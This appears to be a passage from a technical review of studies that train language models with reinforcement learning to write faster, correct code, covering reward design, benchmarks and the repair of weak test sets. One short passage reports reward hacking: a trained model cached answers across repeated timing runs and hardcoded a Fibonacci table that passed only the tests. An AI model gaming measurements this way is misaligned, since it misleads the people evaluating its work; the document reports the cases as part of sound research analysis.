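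In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) gave their model repeated attempts at each problem. In each round, the model receives the problem, an existing program, and a report on whether that program passed the tests and how much time and memory it used. The model writes some reasoning and then a new program. A sandbox called Monolith runs the new program, and the system carries the better of the two programs into the next round. The first round has no existing program, so the model writes one from scratch.

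The model is Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. The problems come from Venus, which Du and colleagues built from LeetCode. The test set has 300 problems, and each Python problem has an average of 106.6 human solutions.

During training the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × efficiency.

Format is +1 if the answer has the required layout and −1 otherwise. Correctness depends on the old program as well as the new one. Repairing a wrong program scores 1 and keeping a correct one correct scores 0.5. Leaving a wrong program wrong scores −0.5, and breaking a correct one scores −1. When the goal is speed, the efficiency score is

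efficiency = tanh((old time − new time) / old time).

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. It leaves small changes almost unaltered and brings very large ones close to −1 or 1. The table gives the reward when the old program is correct and takes 2 seconds, and the new answer has the right format.

| New program | Efficiency | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.1 s | 0.74 | 0.67 |
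| Correct, 1 s | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Correct, 2 s | 0 | 0.45 |
| Correct, 4 s | −0.76 | 0.22 |
| Correct, 60 s | −1.00 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, any speed | 0 | −0.30 |

The last row relies on the paper's appendix, where Du and colleagues set the efficiency score to zero for any program that fails. So although the formula is additive, efficiency adds to the total only when the program is correct.

Du and colleagues also argue that moderate timing noise helps GRPO because it prevents zero-advantage groups. The noise keeps the model changing, but not necessarily in a useful direction. Their version of GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, so a tiny timing difference between identical programs can produce a full-sized update.

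### Imitation, preferences and reinforcement

Afterburner's main experiment compares three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a slow human program and learns to reproduce a faster one. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it receives a program with a better and a worse alternative, and training makes the better one more likely. Both methods use fixed examples, while under GRPO the model writes its own programs and learns from their measured results.

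Du and colleagues score speed by the average percentile among human solutions, where higher is better. After four rounds of revision, the models scored as follows. The last two columns give the speed percentile when the model did not see the performance report or the existing program.

| Training | pass@1 | Speed percentile | Without performance report | Without existing program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
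| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.33% | 26.61 | 25.41 | 25.64 |
| DPO | 51.67% | 28.45 | 27.33 | 25.32 |
| GRPO | 57.00% | 40.81 | 34.15 | 32.17 |

More rounds helped only some of the models. Between rounds 4 and 10, the speed percentile of the model trained with supervised fine-tuning rose only from 26.61 to 26.78, while that of the model trained with GRPO rose from 40.81 to 45.17. The GRPO model's pass@1 reached 61.67 per cent, compared with 27.99 per cent for the untrained model, which had a speed percentile of 12.40.

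Failed programs appear to count as zero in the speed percentile, so part of this increase comes from solving more problems. Dividing the percentile by pass@1 gives a rough figure for the correct programs alone. By this estimate, the untrained model's correct programs ran faster than about 44 per cent of human solutions on average, compared with 55 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 73 per cent after GRPO. Both correctness and speed therefore improved.

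Du and colleagues report in their abstract that efficiency rose from 31 to 45 per cent over the rounds. In the introduction they describe these numbers as a score that combines time and memory, but in their results that score is 38.95 at round 10, and the 45 matches the percentile for time alone.

Du and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning learns superficial patterns and DPO learns fixed preferences, while GRPO develops a more adaptable skill. The scores are consistent with this, but the three models differed in more than their training method. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each made one pass through their examples and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The GRPO model was first fully fine-tuned on 2,071 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which taught it to reason before writing code. It then made 20 passes over 984 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem in each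 pass, or about 315,000 programs in total. This whole procedure worked much better than the other two, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage is due to GRPO.

### More programs slower than every human

Chambon and colleagues point out that, as a side effect of Afterburner's training, the share of programs slower than every human solution rose from 0.33 to 7.33 per cent, or from 1 program to 22 on 300 test problems. Du and colleagues report the same percentages and acknowledge the trade-off.

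| Result on the 300 test problems | Untrained model | GRPO model after 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, faster than every human solution | 0.67% | 8.00% |
| Correct, within the human range | 27.00% | 46.33% |
| Correct, slower than every human solution | 0.33% | 7.33% |
| Failed | 72.00% | 38.33% |

The model also solved many more problems after training, 185 instead of 84, but this cannot fully explain the growth of the slowest category. Some of the new solutions may be brute-force programs for problems that the small model could not solve before, and a slow correct answer is better than none. But the slowest category also grew as a share of correct programs, from about 1 to 12 per cent. The larger Qwen 2.5 7B solved about as many problems without this training, and only 0.67 per cent of its programs were slower than every human solution.

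The reward may have contributed. In the example above, a correct program that takes a minute earns only 0.07 less than one that takes 4 seconds, and 0.45 more than a wrong one. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward correct programs but hardly at all away from extremely slow ones. The reward also compares the new program only with the old one, so cutting a program from 50 seconds to 25 earns as much as cutting one from 0.2 seconds to 0.1, even if every human solution finishes within a second. Monolith allows 90 seconds per program, whereas LeetCode accepts submissions only within its own time limits, so the human solutions probably contain little of the brute-force code that Monolith accepts.

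Another possible cause is the mixture of goals. Du and colleagues trained the model to save time, memory or a combination of the two, and asked for both in their main evaluation. A program can save memory by recomputing values instead of storing them, which takes longer. But the share of programs that used more memory than every human solution also rose, from 0.33 to 10.33 per cent, so trading time for memory does not fully explain the slower programs.

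Du and colleagues blame exploration. They had removed the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, which left the model free to try unusual programs, some of which turned out slow. But the system keeps the better program after every round, so a slow program remains only if no later attempt beats it. The published totals don't show whether the slow programs replaced failures or were new approaches that the model never improved. Finding out would require following individual problems from round to round.

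### Revision and one-shot generation

Speeding up an existing program is easier than writing a fast one at the first attempt. Someone who receives program C from the pair-counting example has a correct solution and knows it takes 6 seconds. The double loop is the obvious part to speed up, and replacing it with a tally is a small change. Someone who has only the problem description must also work out what the program should do and handle the special cases. Chambon and colleagues likewise consider starting from existing code, or receiving repeated feedback, easier than the one-shot task they set their own models.

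A starting program also makes training easier. SuperCoder can earn a reward of about 1 by copying the compiler's code, and Afterburner can earn 0.45 by returning a correct program unchanged. Correct rollouts are then common, and the differences between their rewards come mostly from speed. A model without a starting program may produce more groups in which every program is wrong and all the advantages are zero.

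The SuperCoder and Afterburner projects both tested their models without a starting program. Wei and colleagues gave SuperCoder only the C code, and none of the assembly programs it wrote compiled. In the same test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate fell from 58.5 to 16.0 per cent. SuperCoder had learned to edit assembly code but not to write it from scratch. Afterburner's speed percentile fell less sharply, from 40.81 to 32.17, perhaps because Python is much more familiar to these models.

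Picking the best of several attempts also raises the score by itself. If a model had a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem and each attempt were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 97 per cent of the time. Real attempts by the same model are much more alike, and the supervised model gained almost nothing from six extra rounds. Still, Du and colleagues compare Afterburner after ten rounds with other models' single answers, which gives Afterburner an advantage. Its first answers had a pass@1 of about 47 per cent, and the later rounds added the other 15 points.

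The extra rounds require a set of tests and a sandbox each time the model is used, and the user must wait for up to ten answers. Du and colleagues expect the extra time and setup to be worthwhile for code that will run many times. A model that answers only once needs neither tests nor repeated runs after training.

Of the three projects, only ACECode trained for one-shot generation, and it had the smallest speed gains. This fits the argument that the starting program matters, but the projects also differed in programming language, model and length of tests, so we can't tell from their results how much it matters.

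### What later work kept and dropped

The Meta study returned to one-shot generation but, like Afterburner, used GRPO for training. As in all three earlier projects, a program could earn a reward for speed only if it was correct. The study's isolated timing service, like Monolith, gives each program its own processor core.

Chambon and colleagues at Meta based the reward on a program's rank among human solutions, which Afterburner used only for evaluation. ACECode compares each program with the single fastest human solution, so one exceptional programmer or one lucky timing sets the standard for the whole problem. SuperCoder compares programs with the compiler's output and Afterburner with the previous program, but a model that writes its program in one attempt has neither. The Meta study also used larger test inputs, which avoid running times as short as ACECode's. It compared several rewards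 in a controlled experiment, including weighted sums like Afterburner's.

The Meta study also compared its speed rewards with ordinary pass/fail training. None of the three earlier projects lists such a baseline. Its absence matters little for SuperCoder, because a model trained only on correctness could earn the full reward by copying the compiler's code without making it any faster. But in ACECode and Afterburner, correctness and speed improved together, and pass/fail training alone might have produced part of both gains.

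## Two small training studies with opposite results

Two later projects trained the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, to write faster code and got opposite results. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, which five Alibaba researchers released in August 2025 and published at the AAAI conference in 2026, reports gains in both correctness and efficiency. A March 2026 master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano found that reinforcement learning made the model's code more reliable but hardly faster. Both projects trained the model in two stages and gave no credit for speed to any program that failed a test.

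### Correctness first, then speed

The Alibaba model reads a problem and writes a Python solution. Its training set has 790 LeetCode problems and 2,978 simpler synthetic ones. The researchers first trained the model with DPO, sampling 100 programs per problem and forming pairs from them. In 90 per cent of the pairs, one program is correct and the other wrong, and in 10 per cent both are correct but one is faster. They then used reinforcement learning to train for speed, with 64 rollouts per problem.

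They chose this order after simpler methods gave disappointing results. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own fastest correct programs raised correctness but made its code less efficient on LeetCode problems. The researchers suggest that the model's few correct answers to hard problems were often brute-force programs, so even the fastest was a poor example. DPO with only speed pairs left correctness slightly below the untrained model's.

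The reward in the second stage uses the number of processor instructions, N, instead of seconds. The researchers count them on high-contrast inputs, which they generated to make good and bad algorithms differ widely. A correct program earns

reward = 1 + ln(N_slowest / N) / max(1, ln(N_slowest / N_fastest)),

where the slowest and fastest are the extremes among the correct rollouts for the same problem. (The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. The examples here use the natural one.) A program that fails a test earns 0, and answers without a usable function or in the wrong format earn −0.5 and −1.5.

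If three correct programs execute 1, 2 and 8 million instructions, they receive rewards of 2, 1.67 and 1. If two programs execute 1 and 1.1 million, they receive 1.10 and 1. The logarithm keeps one extremely slow program from making the others' rewards nearly equal, and a small difference in instructions produces only a small difference in reward. The method needs no human solutions because it compares the model's programs only with each other.

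### Why RLOO reacts less to small errors

The researchers compared GRPO with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward, which is nearly the same as subtracting the whole group's average. Unlike common versions of GRPO, RLOO does not then divide by the spread of the rewards.

The division matters most when all programs are correct and almost equally fast. In the table, three of the four rollouts earn exactly 1 and the fourth differs.

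| Fourth rollout | Its reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | −1.00 |
| Correct, 1% fewer instructions | 1.01 | +1.73 | +0.01 |

GRPO updates the model as strongly for a 1 per cent saving in running time, or for a measurement error of that size, as for the difference between correct and incorrect code.

GRPO improved efficiency faster than RLOO, but its correctness began to fall after 5 to 10 of the 30 training episodes, while RLOO's remained stable. When the researchers rounded GRPO's reward so that nearly equal programs counted as equal, its correctness became about as stable as RLOO's. This supports their explanation, because rounding removes the small differences that the division would enlarge.

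The choice of algorithm mattered less once DPO had raised correctness. The scores below are averages over the study's two benchmarks. The paper does not name the algorithm used in its comparison of starting models, but one row matches the GRPO run exactly, so the others presumably used GRPO too.

| Starting model | Algorithm | Efficiency score | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | none | 76.2 | 77.4 |
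| Instruct model | GRPO | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| Instruct model | RLOO | 79.0 | 86.2 |
| After DPO | GRPO | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| After DPO | RLOO | 83.9 | 87.6 |
| Base model, before instruction tuning | GRPO | 85.7 | 83.4 |

After DPO, the two algorithms gave the same efficiency and differed by one point in correctness. The most efficient model skipped the correctness stage and started from the base model, whose answers are more varied. It was about four points less correct than the final model, so the case for training for correctness first rests on the balance between efficiency and correctness.

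The test of the high-contrast inputs is harder to interpret. For the instruct model, these inputs raised the efficiency scores by 2.0 and 2.3 points on the two benchmarks, while pass@1 rose by 0.5 points on one and fell by 3.2 on the other. The paper also reports a much larger efficiency gain for the base model on one benchmark, but the results without high-contrast inputs are identical to the last digit for the base and instruct models, so one of those two rows is probably a copying error.

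### What the 10.18 and 7.75 per cent measure

The main reported gains, 10.18 per cent in correctness and 7.75 per cent in efficiency, are percentage points averaged over the benchmarks EvalPerf and Mercury. Average pass@1 rose from 77.37 to 87.55, and the average efficiency score rose from 76.18 to 83.93. The paper gives no figure for the change in running time, and the efficiency gain does not mean that programs ran 7.75 per cent faster.

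The two efficiency scores also measure different things. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, built EvalPerf from problems with inputs that take a lot of computation. They grouped correct programs written by other language models by efficiency. A new program that is more efficient than the representatives of four groups out of five scores 80 per cent, and the benchmark averages this score over only the problems the model solves.

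*Mercury* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2024) scores a program by where its running time falls between those of the fastest and slowest human solutions. If those solutions take 0.1 and 1.1 seconds, a program that takes 0.2 seconds scores 0.9. A failed program scores zero.

| Training | EvalPerf efficiency | EvalPerf pass@1 | Mercury efficiency | Mercury pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.60 | 77.50 | 74.80 | 77.20 |
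| DPO, correctness pairs only | 84.60 | 87.20 | 71.45 | 87.11 |
| DPO, speed pairs only | 84.80 | 74.70 | 72.21 | 77.30 |
| RLOO only | 81.97 | 82.46 | 76.00 | 89.92 |
| DPO, then RLOO | 88.82 | 84.32 | 79.04 | 90.78 |

The Mercury result is weak evidence of faster code. Dividing efficiency by pass@1, as with Afterburner, gives a rough score for the correct programs alone, which falls from 97 per cent before training to 87 per cent after. This could happen without the old solutions becoming slower. If their score stayed the same, the newly solved problems would average about 31 per cent, which would fit slow solutions to hard problems. The 97 per cent is also suspicious, since the same calculation gives 82 per cent for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model.

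EvalPerf gives better evidence because its efficiency score excludes failures. But DPO on correctness pairs, which carry no information about speed, produced 7.0 of the 11.2 points gained there. Liu and colleagues also found that general instruction tuning improved both correctness and efficiency. The Alibaba paper lists another model, trained only with DPO on an unstated mix of pairs, that scored 88.50 on EvalPerf. Reinforcement learning after DPO therefore added little on this benchmark beyond what DPO on a well-chosen set of pairs could achieve.

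The researchers call the result comparable to a much larger model's. The untrained 32B version averages 78.95 in efficiency and 89.87 in pass@1, so the trained 7B model is ahead on one and behind on the other. The researchers took the 32B figures from *LLM4EFFI* (2025), a study of another method for generating efficient code, and did not remeasure them.

Some of the trained model's programs cheated. The evaluation ran each program several times to stabilise the measurement, and the model learned to cache the answer from the first run so that later runs only looked it up. In another case, the model wrote a table of Fibonacci numbers up to the 30th, which was enough for the tests but failed on larger inputs.

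### The thesis: more correct, hardly faster

In *An LLM-based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Code Optimization*, Angelo Curti gave his models a slow Python program and asked for a faster one that does the same thing. He worked with the energy company Eni, which runs large numerical simulations, and designed the procedure to run on a single graphics processor. His data came from ACEOB, a collection of slow and fast solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces. For each problem he kept the pair with the largest difference in running time, which gave 2,444 training examples, and he tested on 100 others.

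The models first learned to reproduce the fast program of each pair. Curti then trained two of them, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem and one pass through the data. A program that fails any test earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 + 0.25 × speed term + 0.05 × memory term.

The thesis gives the speed term as the new running time divided by the old one, which would reward slower programs. With unchanged memory use, a program that takes half as long would get a reward of 1.175, and one that takes twice as long would get 1.55. Curti's shorter summary of the thesis gives the same ratio. The mistake may be only in the notation, because his measure of speedup has the same form but the text describes values above 1 as improvements. If the training software had used the printed formula, the models could also have pushed the reward well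 above 1.3 by writing slower code, but the reward levelled off near 1. The thesis doesn't establish which formula the software used.

Each program ran in a separate process. Curti repeated every run several times, but does not say how many. He switched off Python's automatic memory clean-up during the measurement and recorded both wall-clock time and processor time. The correctness check was lenient and could accept output lines in a different order or numbers with small rounding differences.

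In the table, speed and memory values above 1 are better, according to the thesis text. The similarity score measures how close the code is to fast human solutions.

| Model | Correct | Speedup | Memory saving | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 44% | 1.053 | 0.888 | 35.13 |
| Qwen 7B, after imitation | 37% | 1.049 | 1.039 | 41.14 |
| Qwen 7B, after GRPO | 72% | 1.007 | 0.644 | 22.05 |
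| DeepSeek 1.3B, untrained | 40% | 1.036 | 0.631 | 30.92 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B, after imitation | 53% | 1.022 | 0.862 | 48.75 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B, after GRPO | 35% | 1.053 | 0.280 | 32.78 |

With 100 test programs, Qwen's rise from 37 to 72 per cent is far too large to be chance, but none of the differences in speedup is large enough to mean much. Imitation did not make the code faster either, though it brought the code closer to the fast human solutions. The same was true of the larger models that Curti trained only by imitation.

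The training reward rose quickly and levelled off near 1, after about 200 steps for Qwen and 500 for DeepSeek. Curti concludes that the models had learned to pass the tests and that the timing signal was too weak and noisy for them to learn anything more from it. He thinks Qwen had moved towards safer programs. Returning the slow program almost unchanged would be the safest choice and would leave the speedup near 1, but it wouldn't explain the change in memory use.

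The plateau does not clearly show that correctness had saturated. Under the printed formula, a correct program with unchanged speed and memory earns 1.3, so an average reward of 1 would mean that about 77 per cent of the rollouts were correct, close to Qwen's 72 per cent on the test set. DeepSeek reached the same plateau but solved only 35 per cent of the test problems, a gap that the thesis does not explain.

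### What could explain the contrast

Part of the difference in results comes from how the studies score efficiency. The thesis reports speedups, whereas half of the Alibaba efficiency average comes from Mercury, where failures count as zero. Curti's Qwen model would have looked successful on a score like Mercury's. If its correct programs had an average position of 0.8 both before and after GRPO, the score would have risen from 0.30 to 0.58 without any program becoming faster.

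Both projects trained the 7B instruct version of Qwen, so model size cannot explain their different results for it. The algorithm is also an unlikely cause. Curti's formula for GRPO does not divide by the spread of rewards, so with eight rollouts each advantage is exactly seven eighths of the RLOO value. His software may have divided by the spread, as common versions do, but ordinary GRPO raised efficiency scores in the Alibaba runs and when Du and colleagues used it to train Afterburner.

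The models' initial correctness may have affected the results. The Alibaba model solved about 77 per cent of the benchmark problems before any training, while Curti's Qwen model was solving 37 per cent on a different task when reinforcement learning began. When a model fails that often, most of the differences in reward within a group come from correctness. In the Alibaba runs, GRPO starting from the DPO-trained model added 2.4 points to the efficiency score, but GRPO starting from the base model did better still. Neither study trained a model that started as low as 37 per cent on the other's problems, so the size of this effect is unknown.

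The test inputs are a more likely explanation. Curti blames the short running times in ACEOB, and repeating runs doesn't help much when the programs take nearly the same time on the inputs. But the Alibaba model's efficiency scores rose even without high-contrast inputs. Curti's set-up could also detect large speedups. GPT-5.2 Codex had an average speedup of 2.94, although it solved only 26 per cent of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.14 with 77 per cent solved. A few extreme ratios may have inflated these averages, but noise alone is unlikely to have hidden a general twofold gain.

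The projects also differed in how heavily they weighted speed and how much they trained, and neither varied these separately. In the Alibaba project, the fastest correct program can receive twice the reward of the slowest, whereas the thesis gives speed a weight of only 0.25. The Alibaba run produced about 7.2 million rollouts, if an episode is one pass through the problems. Curti's produced fewer than 20,000 per model and trained only a small set of added parameters.

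The effect of replacing seconds with instruction counts in the reward is also unknown, because each study used only one of the two measures. Part of the question could be answered with little effort by running Curti's 100 test programs again on much larger inputs and counting the instructions they execute. This would show whether training had produced faster algorithms that his timings missed.

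## DMC-Optim: tests that expose wrong and slow programs

Curti blamed short test runs for his models' lack of speed gains, and Chambon and colleagues at Meta had the same difficulty with their own data. They took their problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive-programming problems that DeepMind released in 2022. Each problem comes with tests and with human solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Chambon and colleagues added correctness tests, which are mostly small inputs meant to catch wrong programs, and optimisation tests, which include large inputs meant to make slow programs take visibly longer. They call the resulting dataset DMC-Optim, after DeepMind Code Contests.

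### Two faults in the original tests

On the 1,000 problems that the study later used for training, the original tests take 0.088 seconds on average, and only 0.42 per cent take more than a second. The median hidden test has 24 characters of input and output combined. On at least half of the problems, the 99th-percentile test takes at most about 2 per cent longer than the median test. The tests therefore require about the same small amount of work, and a fixed delay of 50 ms can be larger than any difference in running time between two programs.

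The original tests also let wrong programs pass. Chambon and colleagues drew a random sample of 300 problems and obtained new correctness tests for 257 of them. On the original tests alone, 81 of the 257 had a false-positive rate above 5 per cent, where the rate is the share of human solutions labelled incorrect that passed every test. A model trained on such a problem can earn the full reward for a wrong program.

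Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, found the opposite error in the same dataset, where tests rejected correct programs. DeepMind had produced most of the tests by mutation, or altering existing inputs, which can break the rules of the problem. Of 1.18 million such tests, only 67.1 per cent obeyed the rules. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected nearly all correct submissions. Wang and colleagues blame invalid tests and problems with several valid answers. For example, a problem may ask for any order of tasks in which each task follows the ones it depends on. Many orders may be right, but a simple comparison accepts only the stored answer.

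### Checking the human solutions

Chambon and colleagues needed both correct and incorrect human solutions to build better tests. Correct solutions supply the expected outputs and, later, the running times for the speed ranking. Incorrect solutions show whether a set of tests still misses mistakes. The team used only Python solutions. Python times are noisier than C++ times, and the researchers expect a method that works in Python to carry over to C++, but they did not test this by training on C++.

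| Step | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 12,275 |
| Remove unclear problems and those found in evaluation benchmarks | 11,468 |
| Keep problems with both correct and incorrect Python solutions | 6,706 |
| Run the solutions again and check their labels | 3,928 |
| Add correctness tests and filter | 3,061 |
| Keep problems that survive every filter on the new tests | 2,978 |
| Require at least one new test of each kind | 2,723 |
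| Require enough spread in running time | 1,302 |

Rerunning the solutions removed 2,778 problems. Chambon and colleagues don't break this number down by cause, but the faults that Wang and colleagues found are a likely explanation. A correct solution may crash on an input that the problem doesn't allow, or fail a test that accepts only one of several right answers.

The solutions still labelled correct after this step passed essentially all of the original tests, but those tests were weak, so some of the solutions could have been wrong.

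### Inputs from a model, outputs from people

Chambon and colleagues had a language model, CWM 32B, write the new inputs. They used a version from before reinforcement learning because they wanted varied answers. The model reads the problem statement and one correct human solution, then writes an input generator, a short Python program that produces random inputs obeying the problem's rules. A generator for correctness tests produces edge cases, small inputs and inputs like the examples in the problem statement. A generator for optimisation tests produces large inputs instead of the small ones. The system samples ten generators per problem and takes 15 inputs from each, so a problem can receive up to 150 new tests of each kind.

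The system gets the expected outputs from human solutions, not from the model. It runs up to ten of these solutions on the 15 inputs and accepts the inputs only if at least two solutions give identical outputs on all 15. For the pair-counting problem, a generator might produce the list 4, 4, 7, 4. Programs A and B both print 3, so 3 becomes the expected output, and program D fails the test because it prints 0.

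Two programs that agree could still contain the same mistake, but comparing them avoids relying on a model's answer to a problem that the model may be unable to solve.

The system accepted 73.0 per cent of the generators for correctness tests and 76.8 per cent of those for optimisation tests. The generators supplied 430,215 correctness tests and 352,740 optimisation tests, an average of more than 100 of each kind per problem. The higher acceptance rate for optimisation tests does not necessarily mean that large inputs are easier to generate, because these tests came after the filters had removed many troublesome problems.

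### Fewer false positives, at a price

On the 257 sampled problems, the new correctness tests cut the mean false-positive rate from 8.27 to 2.11 per cent. The number of problems with a rate above 5 per cent fell from 81 to 27, and the number above 20 per cent fell from 43 to 8.

The share of supposedly correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99 to 89.98 per cent on average. The share did not change on 121 problems, but on 20 problems more than half of these solutions failed. Chambon and colleagues measured all of this before filtering out bad tests.

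A lower false-positive rate alone is weak evidence of a test's quality. Adding a test can never let more wrong programs through, and a test that no program can pass would bring the rate to zero. Three problems, identified by their dataset labels, illustrate the difficulty. They come from a smaller sample of 50, which the researchers examined by hand.

| Problem | Wrong solutions that pass | "Correct" solutions that pass | Main reason for the second change |
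|---|---|---|---|
| train/103 | 32.91% → 0% | 100% → 98.28% | Real bugs |
| train/67 | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% | Tests too slow |
| train/97 | 27.59% → 0% | 100% → 48.00% | Input outside the rules |

On train/103, the new tests caught 26 wrong solutions that had passed the old tests. They rejected only three of the solutions labelled correct, and all three turned out to have bugs.

On train/67, 15 of the 17 correct solutions failed the tests, mostly because the generated inputs took too long to process. The tests caught one wrong solution, but a model trained on them would be penalized for nearly every correct solution.

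On train/97, a generator produced an input that the problem statement forbids, and 13 of the 25 correct solutions failed on it. If the pair-counting problem guarantees a list with at least one number, crashing on an empty list is not a bug. A crash on such an input exposes a wrong program only by chance.

### Filtering tests, solutions and problems

When a supposedly correct solution fails a new test, the test or the solution may be wrong, or the problem may have several valid answers. Chambon and colleagues could not inspect every case by hand, so they set limits at three levels.

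Filters first remove bad tests. They drop a correctness test if more than 20 per cent of the correct solutions time out on it, or if more than 40 per cent crash or print the wrong output. They remove the worst tests first, up to 25 per cent of a problem's new tests for timeouts and then up to 30 per cent of the rest for crashes and wrong outputs. If a problem has more bad results than these limits allow for, the system cannot distinguish bad tests from a bug that many solutions share.

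Solutions labeled correct stay in the dataset only if they pass all the remaining tests, and those labeled incorrect stay only if they fail at least one.

Finally, each problem must keep at least five correct solutions and at least 75 per cent of its original correct solutions, and no more than 5 per cent of its incorrect solutions may pass the tests. If a problem starts with 40 correct and 60 incorrect solutions, at least 30 correct ones must remain and at most three incorrect ones may pass. The researchers calculate this false-positive rate from all the original incorrect solutions. Otherwise, a problem could meet the limit because the system had deleted incorrect solutions that the tests failed to catch.

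These limits are a compromise. On train/77, the new tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.28 to 3.00 per cent but rejected 30 of 154 supposedly correct solutions. Chambon and colleagues kept the problem because it seemed hard, with subtleties the original tests had missed. A stricter limit would have removed many such problems and left mostly easy ones. They dropped train/67, train/97 and train/88. On train/88, only two of eleven correct solutions passed.

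Some problems could not be repaired because the model failed to write a usable generator. On train/24, 61 per cent of the incorrect solutions passed the original tests and there were no new tests to catch them, so the problem was removed.

This round of filtering reduced the 3,928 problems to 3,061. It kept 85.1 per cent of the correct solutions and 69.1 per cent of the incorrect ones. The 5 per cent limit applies only to mistakes that human programmers made. A model in training may produce other wrong programs that pass the tests, and the human solutions cannot show how common those are.

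### How CodeContests+ handles bad tests

CodeContests+ improves the same DeepMind dataset and also uses a language model to write input generators. But Wang and colleagues check each input directly instead of waiting for human solutions to fail. For every problem, the model also writes a validator, a program that reads an input and reports any rule the input breaks. The model then uses the report to correct the generator. A good validator would have rejected the forbidden input on train/97. Validators can also miss violations, because the model sometimes overlooks a rule in the problem statement.

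Wang and colleagues also have the model supply a checker for each problem. If several answers are valid, the checker tests whether the output meets the requirements instead of comparing it with one stored answer. About a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid answers. Chambon and colleagues removed ambiguous problems rather than write checkers, so DMC-Optim probably contains few problems of this type. CodeContests+ keeps 11,690 problems, more than four times as many as DMC-Optim has even before the selection for running time.

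Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later compared several versions of the dataset in *CodeContests-O* by running about 11 million human solutions on them. They also built their own version, in which GPT-5 writes the generators and revises them up to three times after seeing which correct solutions failed and which incorrect ones passed.

| Version | Tests per problem | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected |
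|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests | 96 | 85.18% | 81.52% |
| CodeContests+, smallest set | 25 | 85.68% | 86.03% |
| CodeContests+, largest set | 97 | 83.84% | 89.35% |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 89.37% | 90.89% |

The smallest CodeContests+ set has about a quarter as many tests as the original but rejects more wrong solutions. Larger versions reject even more wrong solutions but also more correct ones, the same trade-off as in the DMC-Optim sample. CodeContests-O rejects the most wrong solutions and the fewest correct ones, although its score may be somewhat inflated because the human solutions used for feedback came from the same collection as those used for scoring.

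The 85.18 per cent for the original dataset is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding. If 4,000 of 10,166 problems accept at most a tenth of their correct solutions, the average over problems cannot exceed about 65 per cent. Cai and colleagues first discarded solutions that failed the public examples, and they probably used checkers for every version, which would explain at least part of the difference.

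Both groups also trained models on the tests. With a 32-billion-parameter model, CodeContests+ raised the share of medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems solved from 78.6 to 81.2 per cent, with smaller gains on easy and hard ones. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 27.1 per cent of all LiveCodeBench problems after training on the original tests, 26.5 per cent with the smallest CodeContests+ set, 29.6 per cent with the largest and 34.6 per cent with CodeContests-O. Better tests generally helped, but the smallest CodeContests+ set produced a slightly worse model than the original tests did, even though that set was better at sorting human solutions.

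All these models received rewards only for correctness. CodeContests+ includes large inputs, but they are meant to make inefficient programs exceed a time limit. With a two-second limit, programs A and B might both pass while C fails. To reward speed, the tests must also reveal the difference in running time between A and B.

### When a timeout is useful

Program C needs 6 seconds on a long list. On a list twice as long, it would need about 24 seconds, which exceeds the sandbox's ten-second limit, while program A finishes in about one second.

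In a correctness test, this timeout is a defect. Program C would have printed the right answer, but it fails the test and receives the same reward as program D, so training would treat C's logic as wrong. The filter therefore removes a correctness test if more than 20 per cent of correct solutions time out on it.

In an optimisation test, the same timeout is useful because it shows that C is much slower than A. Chambon and colleagues therefore keep an optimisation test unless more than 90 per cent of the correct solutions time out. Above that threshold, almost all of them have the same result, so the test no longer separates fast programs from slow ones. A test that every solution finishes immediately has the same problem.

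Different tests should also slow down different solutions. If the same programs time out on every optimisation test, we learn little more from running a hundred tests than from running one. One test might use a very long list, another a list of very large numbers, and a third a list of one repeated value.

A program that times out produces no answer to check. Optimisation tests can still expose a wrong program if it finishes, but only the correctness tests can catch errors in very slow programs.

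Running time depends on an input's contents as well as its size, so the largest inputs are not always the slowest. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of quicksort, a common sorting method. A simple version needs about 50 million comparisons to sort 10,000 numbers that start in reverse order, but fewer than 200,000, on average, if the same numbers are shuffled first. The paper's system, WEDGE, uses a language model to identify conditions that make a particular program slow, such as a list in reverse order. A fuzzer, a tool that tries many altered inputs, then searches for inputs that meet those conditions. When an existing code-improvement tool used the resulting tests as feedback, program efficiency improved by about 10 percentage points more than with the original CodeContests tests.

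WEDGE ran the fuzzer for an hour on each solution, which would take a lot of compute for a large training set. The generators in DMC-Optim need less compute, but they may miss inputs whose structure, rather than size, makes programs slow.

### Measuring the spread of running times

A speed reward provides little signal on problems whose rules allow only small inputs. Chambon and colleagues screen these out by checking how much the running time varies between optimisation tests, a property they call duration filterability.

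For each test j, they average the running times of the correct human solutions to get a typical time d_j. They then calculate

robust CV = interquartile range of d_1, …, d_N / median of d_1, …, d_N.

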